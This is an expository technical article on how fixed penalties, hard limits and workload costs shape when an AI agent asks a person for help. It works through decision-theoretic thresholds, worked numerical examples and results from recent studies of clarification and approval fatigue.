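# Penalties, Limits and Workload Costs for an AI Agent's Requests for Human Help

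## The choice between asking and acting alone

An AI agent is a program, now built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps. It reads some files, runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step. Most agents can also stop to ask a person a question. A question here means any message in which the agent asks for information, a decision or an action before it goes on, such as "Which of the two invoices do you mean?" or "May I run this command?" People have limited time to answer, so designers penalize or limit asking.

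In machine learning, an agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its steps. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first request to the scoring of the result, and the reward is the score. In reinforcement learning, the agent goes through many episodes, and training adjusts the policy to make steps that led to high reward more likely.

At each step of an episode the agent can ask, or it can act on what it has. If questions are free and only the task counts towards the reward, there is little reason ever to hold back, since an answer sometimes helps and seldom hurts. (In practice many agents ask too little rather than too much, but that is a fact about how they were built, and a charge has to work on top of it.)

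### The value of an answer

Decision theorists have long put prices on information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), on the timing of clarifications, traces the idea to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. For an agent, the value of asking is the expected gain in task reward from having the person's answer, compared with acting alone. When a task simply succeeds or fails, that comes to:

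value of asking = (chance of success with help − chance of success alone) × stakes

The value of asking is the increase in the agent's chance of success multiplied by the stakes, which are the difference in reward between success and failure. If an agent has a 60% chance of success alone and a 90% chance with an answer, and the stakes are 2, the value of asking is 0.6. If the agent has a 99% chance alone, even a perfect adviser adds almost nothing unless the stakes are enormous. The value is also near zero if the agent has a 30% chance alone but the user has no more relevant information than the agent.

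Now put a price on the question. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works this out for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one, and the arithmetic carries over to a human helper. Let *b* be the small model's chance of a correct answer, *q* the helper's, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *γ* the cost of handing over. Handing over costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L* in expectation, and finishing alone costs (1 − *b*)*L*. The first is smaller exactly when

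(*q* − *b*) × *L* > *γ*

which is to say, when the value of asking exceeds the charge. (Two refinements pull in opposite directions: carrying on alone uses computing time, which favours handing over, while one more step of work may settle the doubt for free, which favours waiting.)

The asking threshold is the point where the inequality changes direction. The agent asks above this threshold and acts alone below it. Penalties, limits and workload costs all work by setting the threshold. A fixed penalty sets it directly, while a hard limit does so by leaving one fewer question for later each time the agent asks. An average limit works through a penalty that changes, and a workload cost raises or lowers the threshold as the person's workload changes during the day.

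The same test applies to real tasks, which have more than two outcomes. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, simulates the possible replies to a candidate question, and works out how good its best action would be after each reply. It averages these values, then subtracts the value of acting at once and a cost per question. The agent asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

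The value of asking depends on whether the answer changes the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built planning tasks with hidden facts and used a solver to compute how much not knowing each fact could worsen the result. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so asking about it has no value. The true price of maltose does change the best blend. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that rank questions by how much uncertainty they remove, because these methods can score a question highly even when its answer has no bearing on the task.

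The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In a ride-scheduling task from the same set, Tang and colleagues measured how much an agent could lose by not knowing that a vehicle had to be back by 10:00, on a scale where 1 is total failure. The possible loss was 0.353 for an agent with only the written records and 0.007 for one that had already learned the other hidden facts.

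The choice between asking and acting alone depends on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. An agent that is confidently wrong puts the value of asking near zero, so almost any penalty for asking will keep it from doing so. Shaikh proves that the excess cost of a threshold rule depends on how well calibrated the agent is, meaning how closely its stated chances of success match how often it succeeds.

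Language models may also fail to apply the threshold even when they have the numbers they need. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, with the option of consulting an expert for a stated score penalty. At the highest penalty, a correct expert answer scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer without help scored 0, so asking was always the worse choice. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model. They could read the penalty correctly, but when given the accuracies and penalties, they picked the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. This rose to 83.4% to 99.7% when the prompt supplied the two expected scores, which suggests that much of the failure lies in working out the comparison. Stating a penalty in the prompt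 is therefore not enough to make the threshold hold; training has to instil the rule or separate code has to apply it.

### One hundred tasks a day

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and could ask one question about each. The value of asking is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so ten tasks fall between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Assume for now that the agent's estimates are right and the person always answers carefully.

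With a threshold of *t*, the agent asks 100 × (1 − *t*) questions, and the answers add 50 × (1 − *t*²) units of reward. At a threshold of 0, it asks 100 questions and gains 50 units. Raising the threshold to 0.5 halves the number of questions but keeps three quarters of the gain, or 37.5 units. The ten least valuable questions add 0.5 units in total, while the ten most valuable add 9.5.

### What a question costs the person

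The penalty for asking should reflect the actual burden of a question. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) assign separate penalties to three parts of this burden: the interruption when a question arrives, the time it takes to answer, and the delay while the task remains unfinished. They describe two coding agents that work for the same person and have both stopped to ask a question. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the first agent could have found its answer in the project's records, its question is needlessly delaying the second. Waiting is less of a problem for an agent that can work on other parts of the task, and such an agent can do better by asking early.

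Interruption can easily be the largest burden of asking a human for help. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers interrupted during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes for those interrupted during architecture and security work. By those figures, a programmer who spends ten seconds typing a reply may lose half an hour of work.

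*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that asks a customer to confirm their only order with an agent that proposes a replacement only the customer can approve. Each asks once, so counting questions gives both the same score. The paper's alternative measure adds one unit per question, up to one more if the message is hard to read, and up to one more if the question was avoidable. To test it, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, which a plain count could not have separated. Leaving ties aside, people agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort.

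Unlimited asking is not the safe default it appears to be, mainly because people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this pattern, which is usually called approval fatigue.

Some of the most direct figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so people do push back when a request seems worth reading. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and less often late in a session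 than early on. The rate may be higher in real use, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing the prompts with an automated check. But even at three times that rate, users would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

Surveys by outside researchers suggest the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Since these developers are careful with code, the prompts are a likelier cause than carelessness. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they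 may only reflect fatigue.

Some users turn the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval of every action played a part in 80 of them. Without it, those users would have faced hundreds of prompts per session. When an agent asks too often, such users stop reviewing its actions altogether.

In the formula, fatigue lowers the chance of success with help on important and trivial questions alike. Suppose the person who faces all 100 questions gives useful answers to only a random half of them. The day's gain falls from 50 to 25. An agent that asked only the 50 most valuable questions, and got a careful answer to each, would gain 37.5. Even without counting the person's time, unlimited asking would gain more than this only if the person stayed careful on more than three quarters of the questions.

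### Informative, routine and suppressed questions

An informative question is one whose answer the agent needs, cannot get elsewhere and could act on. Zhang and colleagues use a similar test, in which the task must require an answer that is missing from the conversation, that no tool can retrieve and that the user can supply. A routine question is one the agent asks out of habit or because asking has little downside, and its answer rarely changes anything. A suppressed question is one worth asking that the agent does not ask, either because of the penalty or because of how developers trained it.

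Researchers measure how an agent chooses between asking and acting alone with three numbers: how many questions it asks, what share of them were worth asking (precision), and what share of the needed questions it asked (recall). Any one of these is misleading by itself. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify vague instructions, reports that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask. Precision doesn't show whether an agent asked too few questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed key facts from database tasks. About 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions and about 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's were relevant, but GPT-5.3-Codex obtained 14% of the missing facts and Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61%. Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that finds four of five missing facts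 with fifty questions scores 80%. Trinh and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which gives that agent 14.5%.

By these measures, current agents ask too little and often ask the wrong questions. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, tested seven agents on phone tasks where only the user knew some of the details. The best agent obtained about 44% of those details, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' requests were necessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports worse results. Of 609 questions from computer-using agents, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% something the user had already stated, and 23% nothing relevant. Not all of the 53% were unnecessary, since some will have been confirmations that the user wanted.

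Tang and colleagues ran perhaps the cleanest test, pairing each fact that changes the best plan with a similar-sounding fact that does not. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding ones. The models seem to choose questions largely by how important a topic sounds.

None of the three numbers separately measures the questions an agent withheld because of the penalty for asking. Recall is low both when the penalty deters the agent from asking and when the agent never notices that it lacks information. Lowering the penalty helps only in the first case. To distinguish the two, one has to run the same agent without the penalty and see which additional questions it asks.

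### The four charges

| Charge | What the designer sets | What is left to vary | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A constant amount off the reward for every question | The number of questions | Training, use or both |
| Hard limit | A maximum number of questions in a task or period | The threshold, which depends on how many questions remain | Training, use or both |
| Average limit | A maximum on the expected number of questions | The multiplier (an adjustable penalty) and the number of questions in any single task | Mainly training |
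| Workload cost | A rule that ties the charge to the person's queue, fatigue or effort | The charge itself, and with it the number of questions | Both, with live information about the person in use |

When a penalty for asking is applied during training, it becomes part of the agent's policy, and the agent keeps using the threshold it learned even when the person has time to answer more questions. A designer can quickly change a penalty applied during use, but a filter on outgoing questions can only pass or block the questions the agent produces, so it cannot restore those that training has removed.

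## A fixed penalty for each question

The rule for responding to a fixed penalty comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) considered a machine that can either name a character or reject it. Rejected characters are rescanned or sent to a human inspector. Rejecting prevents some mistakes, but it wastes effort on characters that the machine would have read correctly.

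### Chow's rule

Let *m* be the probability that the machine's best guess is right. A wrong reading costs *W*ₑ, a correct one costs *W*c, and a rejection costs *W*ᵣ. The expected cost of going ahead with the guess is (1 − *m*)*W*ₑ + *mW*c, so the machine should reject when

(1 − *m*)*W*ₑ + *mW*c > *W*ᵣ

Subtracting *W*c from both sides and dividing by *W*ₑ − *W*c gives

1 − *m* > (*W*ᵣ − *W*c) / (*W*ₑ − *W*c)

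The left side is the chance of an error, and the right side is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. If a correct reading carries no penalty and asking carries a penalty of *c*, the rule becomes (1 − *m*)*W*ₑ > *c*, so the agent asks only when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 2 for an error and 0.5 for asking, the agent asks whenever the chance of an error is above 25%.

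*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a rule that applies even when some errors are worse than others. The machine calculates the expected loss of each possible output and declines to answer if even the smallest exceeds the penalty. If the two are equal, answering and declining are equally good.

Chow's rule assumes that the inspector is always right, so it adds no penalty for mistakes after a rejection. A person who answers an agent's question can be wrong, so the agent has to compare the penalty for asking with how much it expects the answer to reduce its loss, not with the whole expected loss. An agent that applied Chow's rule unchanged would ask too often, especially on tasks where the person could not help.

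Chow also shows that a high enough penalty stops all rejections. With *n* possible characters, the best guess has a probability of at least 1/*n*, so the chance of an error is never above 1 − 1/*n*. An agent choosing between two options is therefore wrong at most half the time, and a penalty of half the stakes is enough to stop it from asking for help.

### A penalty of 0.8 in the running example

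In the earlier example, the agent has 100 tasks a day, and the value of asking is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. With a penalty of 0.8 per question, it asks only about the 20 tasks where asking is worth more than that. The answers add 18 of the possible 50 units of reward, and the penalties total 16 units, so the net gain is 2.

If a question's true cost to the person is 0.8, no policy does better than a penalty of 0.8. If the true cost is only 0.2, the agent's 20 questions bring a net gain of 18 − 4 = 14 units, whereas a penalty of 0.2 would have led to 80 questions and a net gain of 48 − 16 = 32. The loss from a wrong penalty in this example is 50 × (penalty − true cost)², so an error of 0.1 in either direction loses half a unit a day, and an error of 0.6 loses 18.

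The penalty only has to be roughly right, but setting it too high is harder to notice than setting it too low. An agent with too high a penalty stops asking questions and its results get somewhat worse, whereas one with too low a penalty annoys the user with a stream of questions.

Chow found a way to measure what silence costs, at least for character readers. His threshold equals the rate at which rejections trade against errors, so an engineer can compute the error rate from the number of rejections at each threshold, without checking a single reading. The same sum works for an agent. When the penalty rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the agent in the example drops ten questions, each worth between 0.7 and 0.8, and so gives up about 7.5 units. Adding up such steps gives the total reward that a penalty forgoes. (This assumes that the agent's estimates are right. A badly calibrated agent drops the wrong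 questions, and the counts do not reveal it.)

### Subtracting a penalty and discounting the reward

Some designers multiply the reward by a discount factor for each question instead of subtracting a penalty. Let *p*₀ be the chance of success without help and *p*₁ the chance with it, and let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The agent should ask when *p*₁ − *c* > *p*₀ under a subtracted penalty *c*, or when *d* × *p*₁ > *p*₀ under a discount factor *d*.

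The two rules can disagree in both directions. Here they are with *c* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.8:

| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone (*p*₀) | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Success with help (*p*₁) | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Expected reward from asking, penalty subtracted | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Expected reward from asking, discount applied | 0.16 | 0.736 |
| Best choice under the subtracted penalty | Act alone | Ask |
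| Best choice under the discount | Ask | Act alone |

This is because a discount of 0.8 removes a fifth of the chance of success, which is 0.04 on the hard task and 0.184 on the easier one. The discount removes as much as the subtracted penalty when *p*₁ is 0.75, less when *p*₁ is lower, and more when it is higher.

Discounts therefore favour questions about tasks that the agent will probably fail anyway, such as fixing an obscure bug, because an answer can double a small chance of success. With subtracted penalties, the agent has more reason to ask about tasks that it usually gets right but where the remaining failures matter, such as sending a payment.

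Subtracting a fixed penalty for each question reflects the person's time more accurately than discounting the reward. Under a discount, an agent that asks and then fails receives no penalty for asking, even though the person spent just as long answering. A discount makes more sense when asking reduces the value of the result, for instance by delaying it.

A discount also works only if failure scores exactly zero. If failure scores −1, one question changes that to −0.8, so an agent that expects to fail can improve its score by asking a useless question first.

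### Training with a discount

In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward that was reduced when the model asked for help. The helper was a search tool, not a person, so the experiment tests whether a reduced reward can teach a model to ask selectively, but it doesn't test the effects of fatigue or careless answers.

The model answered factual questions from three datasets, either from memory or after up to five searches. Before the discount, a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. During training the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the discount reduced an attempt's reward according to how many more searches it used than the correct attempt with the fewest. In the exponential version, each extra search multiplied the reward by 0.5 on one dataset and by 0.8 on the other two. If no attempt succeeded from memory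 but one succeeded after a single search, the first search did not reduce the reward.

Gul and colleagues compared this with a gentler curve and a strict rule. Under the strict rule, an attempt that searched earned nothing if any other attempt had found the right answer without searching. (One lucky guess among the 16 was enough to wipe out the reward for every attempt that had searched.)

The table gives each trained model's accuracy, then its average number of searches per question. The model without a discount could search at most three times.

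| Training | Natural Questions | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search allowed | 26.0%, 0 | 26.5%, 0 | 9.2%, 0 |
| Search without a discount | 57.3%, 1.00 | 56.3%, 3.00 | 45.4%, 2.98 |
| Gentle discount | 59.8%, 1.00 | 55.4%, 1.14 | 46.0%, 1.60 |
| Exponential discount | 54.4%, 0.65 | 53.8%, 1.07 | 44.3%, 1.53 |
| Strict discount | 56.4%, 0.64 | 53.3%, 1.10 | 46.2%, 1.64 |

On HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a question can need several facts, the discounts cut searches by between 45% and 64% and lowered accuracy by at most about three points. On Natural Questions, where one search is normally enough, the gentle discount changed nothing and the model searched every time. Under the strict rule, it answered 36% of these questions from memory, and 57% of those answers were right, compared with 56% when it searched.

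The searches that remained were mostly informative. After Gul and colleagues trained the model with the strict discount on Natural Questions, it tried to search on 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. The searches on questions it always got right were routine. The model answered the other 15% of the questions it always got wrong from memory, and these count as suppressed searches.

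These results depended on how training started. Before applying the discount, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples per dataset in which the number of searches was random, from zero to two. The examples contained no hint about when to search, and 35% ended in a wrong answer, so they only got the model used to searching different numbers of times. Without this step, the strict discount drove searches to zero on HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and accuracy fell to 27% and 10%. The exponential discount did the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The discounts were the same with and without this step, so they cannot by themselves explain why the searches disappeared.

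The models failed in the opposite way when the researchers replaced the search tool with one that returned the correct answer. Within 50 training steps, every model learned to ask every time, even under the strict discount. Gul and colleagues prove that the best policy is to answer alone whenever the model's chance of being right exceeds the highest discounted reward it could get with help. These models knew some of the answers, so always asking was not the best policy. But it is easy to learn early in training, and it earns some reward on most questions before the model has learned to pick out the ones it can answer.

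This result should worry anyone who plans to train an agent with people as helpers, since a knowledgeable colleague is more like the perfect helper than like a search engine. But it comes from one small model and one training method, and the researchers suggest that an algorithm that explores more widely might succeed.

### Prices for different types of question

A single penalty applies equally to "Is this the right laptop?" and "How do I get to the laptop?" *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead sets separate penalties for the questions of a simulated robot that has to find one particular object in a building with several similar ones. The penalty is 0.182 for a question about the object's appearance, 0.162 for one about the room or region, 0.240 for one about the route, and 0.103 for a request to confirm a candidate. A failed search scores zero, and a successful one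 scores exp(−total penalty).

This is a discount with a different rate for each type of question. One route question multiplies the score by 0.79, and one confirmation multiplies it by 0.90. A route question is therefore worth asking only if it raises the robot's chance of success by at least 27% of its current level, and a confirmation only if it raises that chance by at least 11%.

Zhao and colleagues based the penalties on five collections of navigation instructions and dialogues written by people. A language model labelled the cues in them by how much each one narrows down the search, and the more informative types received higher penalties. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because the score should show how much of the navigation the robot did itself. But a penalty meant to protect people should depend on the effort of answering, and one that rises with the value of the answer discourages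 the most helpful questions. Ranking questions by effort may give a partly similar order, because describing a route takes longer than saying yes, but nobody timed the answers.

The researchers ran four existing navigation agents twice, once with unrestricted questions and once with the agents taking the penalty for each question into account. The best of the four, GTA, went from 8.25 questions per search to 3.44. Its success rate fell only from 26.7% to 26.0%, while its discounted score rose from 6.4 to 15.9. Two others also asked less than half as often and stayed within about half a percentage point of their earlier success rates. More than half of the questions these three agents had originally asked evidently did little to help them succeed.

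The fourth agent, COIN, did worse. It went from asking 3.58 questions about routes per search to asking none, and its success rate fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. The saving for the other three cannot be attributed to the penalties alone, because the agents also saw how many questions they had left. Zhao and colleagues only prompted the agents, so the experiment does not show what these penalties would do in training.

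### The penalty and the scale of the reward

In Chow's formula, only the ratio of the penalty to the loss from an error matters. A penalty of 0.15 therefore means little unless we know the value of a success. If a success is worth 1, asking is worthwhile only if the answer raises the chance of success by at least 15 percentage points. If a success is worth 10, 1.5 points are enough, and if it is worth 0.1, the agent should never ask.

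In the running example, a penalty of 0.8 leads to 20 questions a day. If the agent moves to tasks with half the stakes, the values of asking run from 0 to 0.5, and the same penalty stops every question. With ten times the original stakes, the values run from 0 to 10 and the agent asks 92 questions a day.

This is a fault only if the reward's units are arbitrary. If the reward and the penalty are both in dollars, or in minutes of someone's time, then 92 questions is the right number for tasks that matter ten times as much, and the designer should leave the penalty alone. But rewards in training are rarely in such units. A programming task may give a reward of 1 when all the tests pass, whether the program is a toy or a payroll system, and another team may score the same task out of 100. Changing an arbitrary scale changes how often the agent asks, even though the task is the same, so the designer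 has to reset the penalty.

A discount avoids this problem, because multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change whether *d* × *p*₁ > *p*₀. But the agent then also ignores real differences in stakes, so it gives up as much accuracy to avoid a question about the payroll as to avoid one about the toy.

A confidence threshold, such as "ask until 90% sure", has the same drawback. Dong and colleagues tested their method on an animal guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, with a range of penalties per question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and unlike the alternatives, it didn't need a new setting for each task and penalty. Someone still had to set the value of a right answer, such as 1 for naming the animal and 10 for a correct diagnosis, and state the penalty for a question on the same scale.

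That decision is often the hard part. As Franc and colleagues point out, the costs of errors and of rejections may come in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a doctor's time. A designer who cannot put a price on a question can instead set a maximum error rate for the cases that the machine handles alone. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy still compares the expected loss with a threshold. The designer has then chosen a price for asking without naming it. (A limit on the average number of questions implies a price in the same way.)

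### Agents that take the penalty as an input

Since training builds the penalty into the policy, every change of task or user could mean training the model again. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that reads the price of a question in its prompt. The reward was

accuracy − *α* × number of questions − *β* × number of words in the answer

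with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The model, Gemma 2 9B, could answer directly, ask the user what they meant, or give several answers to cover several meanings. Asking pays when it raises the expected accuracy by more than *α* points.

In training, the penalty *α* was 0, 2 or 20, and a second language model played the user. For each ambiguous query, the researchers sampled many conversations at each combination of penalties. They found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the user's possible meanings, then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging over the meanings kept the model from learning to imitate lucky guesses.

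The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty rose. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, it asked for clarification in 55% of conversations with no penalty, 43% with a penalty of 2 and 18% with a penalty of 20. At penalties not used in its training, its rate of asking was between the rates for the neighbouring penalties. Prompting alone was less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, from 34% to 22%, so newer models may need less training to respond to a penalty.

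The model learned to ask less when the penalty rose, but it was much less reliable at choosing which questions to drop. Berant and colleagues looked at cases in which raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice. The model made the right switch in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and in 62% on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. Of the switches it made, 49% were correct on AmbigQA and 58% on PACIFIC.

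The model struggles partly because it has to compare the penalty with its own chances of success, which it estimates badly. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) supplied an estimate of those chances. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 factual questions and could look up a document for each, but doing so multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65, which was stated in the prompt. The best rule is to look up the document when the discount factor times the chance of success with it is at least the chance of success without it. The model's choices followed no clear pattern when the prompt gave only the discount factor, but they came close to following this rule when the prompt also gave a calibrated estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly without the document.

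The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. The gain may be small partly because, as in the running example, wrong choices near the threshold lose little reward.

The estimates made a clearer difference to behaviour in a coding task, where the model had to read a data file of unknown format. It could run a small test first or try its code at once, and the relative penalties for these two actions varied. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model always tested first, whatever the penalties, even though they were part of its task. A model that also received estimates of the likely format, from a predictor that was right 67% of the time, more often tried its code at once when the penalty for a failed attempt was low.

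Stating the penalty in the prompt removes the need to retrain the model whenever the penalty changes, as long as the model can judge what an answer is worth, but the penalty still has to be scaled to the task's stakes. The model from Berant and colleagues takes the penalty in points of accuracy, which is 100 × *c*/*L* for a question with penalty *c* on a task with stakes *L*. If *c* is 0.15, the prompt should state 15 when success is worth 1, 1.5 when it is worth 10, and 30 when it is worth 0.5. The last value is outside the range used in training. The designer still has to know *c* and *L*, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring penalties from users' preferences to future work.

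## A hard limit on the number of questions

Under a hard limit, an agent has no fixed penalty to weigh against the value of a question. If it can ask 20 questions across 100 tasks, it has to work out for itself how valuable a question must be to justify using one of the 20, and that threshold changes over the day.

### The counter

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, study an agent that makes a series of moves without full knowledge of its surroundings, one of which can be to ask a helper what to do next. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent asks, or can add a counter to what the agent observes. The counter starts at the maximum number of questions and drops by one with each question. When it reaches zero, the agent can no longer ask.

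The agent has to see the counter of remaining questions because the right choice depends on it. A question worth 0.6 may be a good use of one of ten remaining questions but a poor use of the last one. Without the counter, the agent can only learn a compromise between the two cases. With a maximum of *N* questions, the counter turns each situation into *N* + 1 versions, but this adds fairly little computation because the agent observes the counter directly and never has to estimate it.

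Asmar and Kochenderfer tested a penalty for asking and a limit on questions in separate experiments, with a program as the helper. In a pursuit game, asking took up a turn but was otherwise unrestricted. An agent that learned from experience how far to trust the helper asked a nearly perfect one 3.0 times per round and a random one 0.3 times. In the other experiment, with a limit of one question per round, agents did only modestly better than an agent that never asked, and did worse than it once the helper's advice had deteriorated.

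In another game, each question reduced the agent's reward by one unit. Agents that had to learn how far to trust the helper never asked anything, even when the helper was nearly perfect. They did not expect a first question to be worth the lost reward, so they never found out how good the helper was. An agent that assumed good advice from the start asked the nearly perfect helper about 2.7 times per round and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for an agent without help. A hard limit is less likely to discourage the first question, since asking it only leaves the agent with one fewer question for later.

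The designer also has to decide which messages count toward the limit and what happens when the agent reaches it. Zhang and colleagues limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions. Identity checks and confirmations required by company policy did not count, but any message that included an optional request did. Once an agent had used its allowance, the software refused further requests and told the agent to rely on its best judgment. If the agent kept asking, the user got a fixed message saying that the agent could make no further progress. For three GPT models, the rate of such messages was 6.2% with a limit of one and 2.6% with a limit of three. Some exemptions are also needed for safety, since an agent that has used its allowance on minor details should still be able to ask before it deletes a database.

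### Working backwards from the last task

Suppose the agent has one question left, and the value of asking on each task is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent learns this value only when it reaches the task, and it cannot go back to ask about an earlier one.

On the last task, a saved question has no value, so the threshold is 0 and the agent should ask if the answer would help at all.

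The threshold on the second-to-last task is 0.5, because an agent that saves its question will use it on the last task whatever that task is worth, for an average gain of 0.5.

If the agent saves its question on the third-last task, it has two more chances to use it. Half the time, asking on the second-last task is worth more than 0.5, and the agent then asks and gains 0.75 on average. Otherwise it waits for the last task and gains 0.5 on average. Saving the question is therefore worth the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625, so the agent should ask on the third-last task only if asking is worth more than that.

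If the threshold on one task is *θ*, the threshold on the task before it is (1 + *θ*²)/2. This gives thresholds of 0.695 on the fourth-to-last task and 0.850 on the tenth-to-last.

The same method works for any number of questions. Kong and Murthy (2026), in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics*, set it out for a seller with *k* items and a line of *n* buyers, which is mathematically the same problem. Let *V*(*n*, *k*) be the expected reward from the best use of *k* questions on *n* tasks. With *n* tasks left, including the current one, the agent should ask when

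value of asking ≥ *V*(*n* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

The right side is the extra reward the agent would get on the later tasks if it had one more question. Economists call this the shadow price of a question. The table gives the resulting thresholds.

| Tasks left, including this one | 1 question left | 2 questions left | 3 questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.500 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
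| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Uniformly bounded regret in the multi-secretary problem* (2017), which frames the same problem as hiring, proves that the best threshold does not depend on the reward collected so far, so an agent that has collected little reward has no reason to ask more freely.

The threshold is zero whenever the agent has at least as many questions as tasks left. If it reaches the last ten of its 100 tasks with ten questions left, it should ask about all ten, although one of those questions will typically be worth less than 0.1. A hard limit therefore makes the agent save its questions early and use them freely at the end, when the person gets a run of routine ones. A limit that is too generous from the start does not restrain the agent.

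The exact thresholds require the agent to know how many tasks are coming and how their values vary. Kong and Murthy also analyse a simpler rule, which sets the threshold so that the chance of asking equals the number of questions left divided by the number of tasks left. With one question and three tasks, its thresholds are 0.667, 0.5 and 0, and it earns 0.694 units on average, compared with 0.695 for the exact thresholds. The rule does much worse when a few questions are worth far more than the rest. With a single question and many tasks, it guarantees only about half the reward of the best policy, but the gap closes as more questions are allowed.

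Even a constant threshold with a counter works well when the allowance is large. According to a formula that Kong and Murthy cite, an agent that can ask *k* questions and uses a well-chosen constant threshold gets at least about 1 − 1/√(2π*k*) of what it could get if it knew every value in advance. For 20 questions, that is 91%.

### A limit with a small penalty

The rush at the end happens because an unused question is worthless after the last task. A penalty gives the agent a reason to leave a question unused. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the agent asks on the last task only if the answer is worth more than 0.3. It asks 70% of the time and gains an average of 0.35 after the penalty when it does, so a question saved for the last task is worth 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. On the second-last task, the answer therefore has to be worth at least 0.3 + 0.245 = 0.545 for the agent to ask.

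| Task, with one question left | Limit only | Limit and penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0 | 0.300 |
| Second-last | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| Third-last | 0.625 | 0.649 |
| Tenth-last | 0.850 | 0.853 |

The formula (1 + *θ*²)/2 still gives each earlier threshold, but the series now starts from 0.3. The penalty adds 0.3 to the threshold on the last task but only 0.003 on the tenth-to-last, so it hardly affects the agent while questions are scarce.

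With one question for three tasks, an agent under the limit alone always uses its question, 31% of the time on the last task. With a penalty added to the limit, it leaves the question unused 11% of the time. If the actual burden of a question on the person is 0.3, the penalty raises the average net gain only from 0.395 to 0.410. The penalty helps more when the limit is too generous. With ten questions for ten tasks, an agent under the limit alone asks about every task, for a net gain of 2 units, while an agent that also faces the penalty asks seven questions on average, for a net gain of 2.45.

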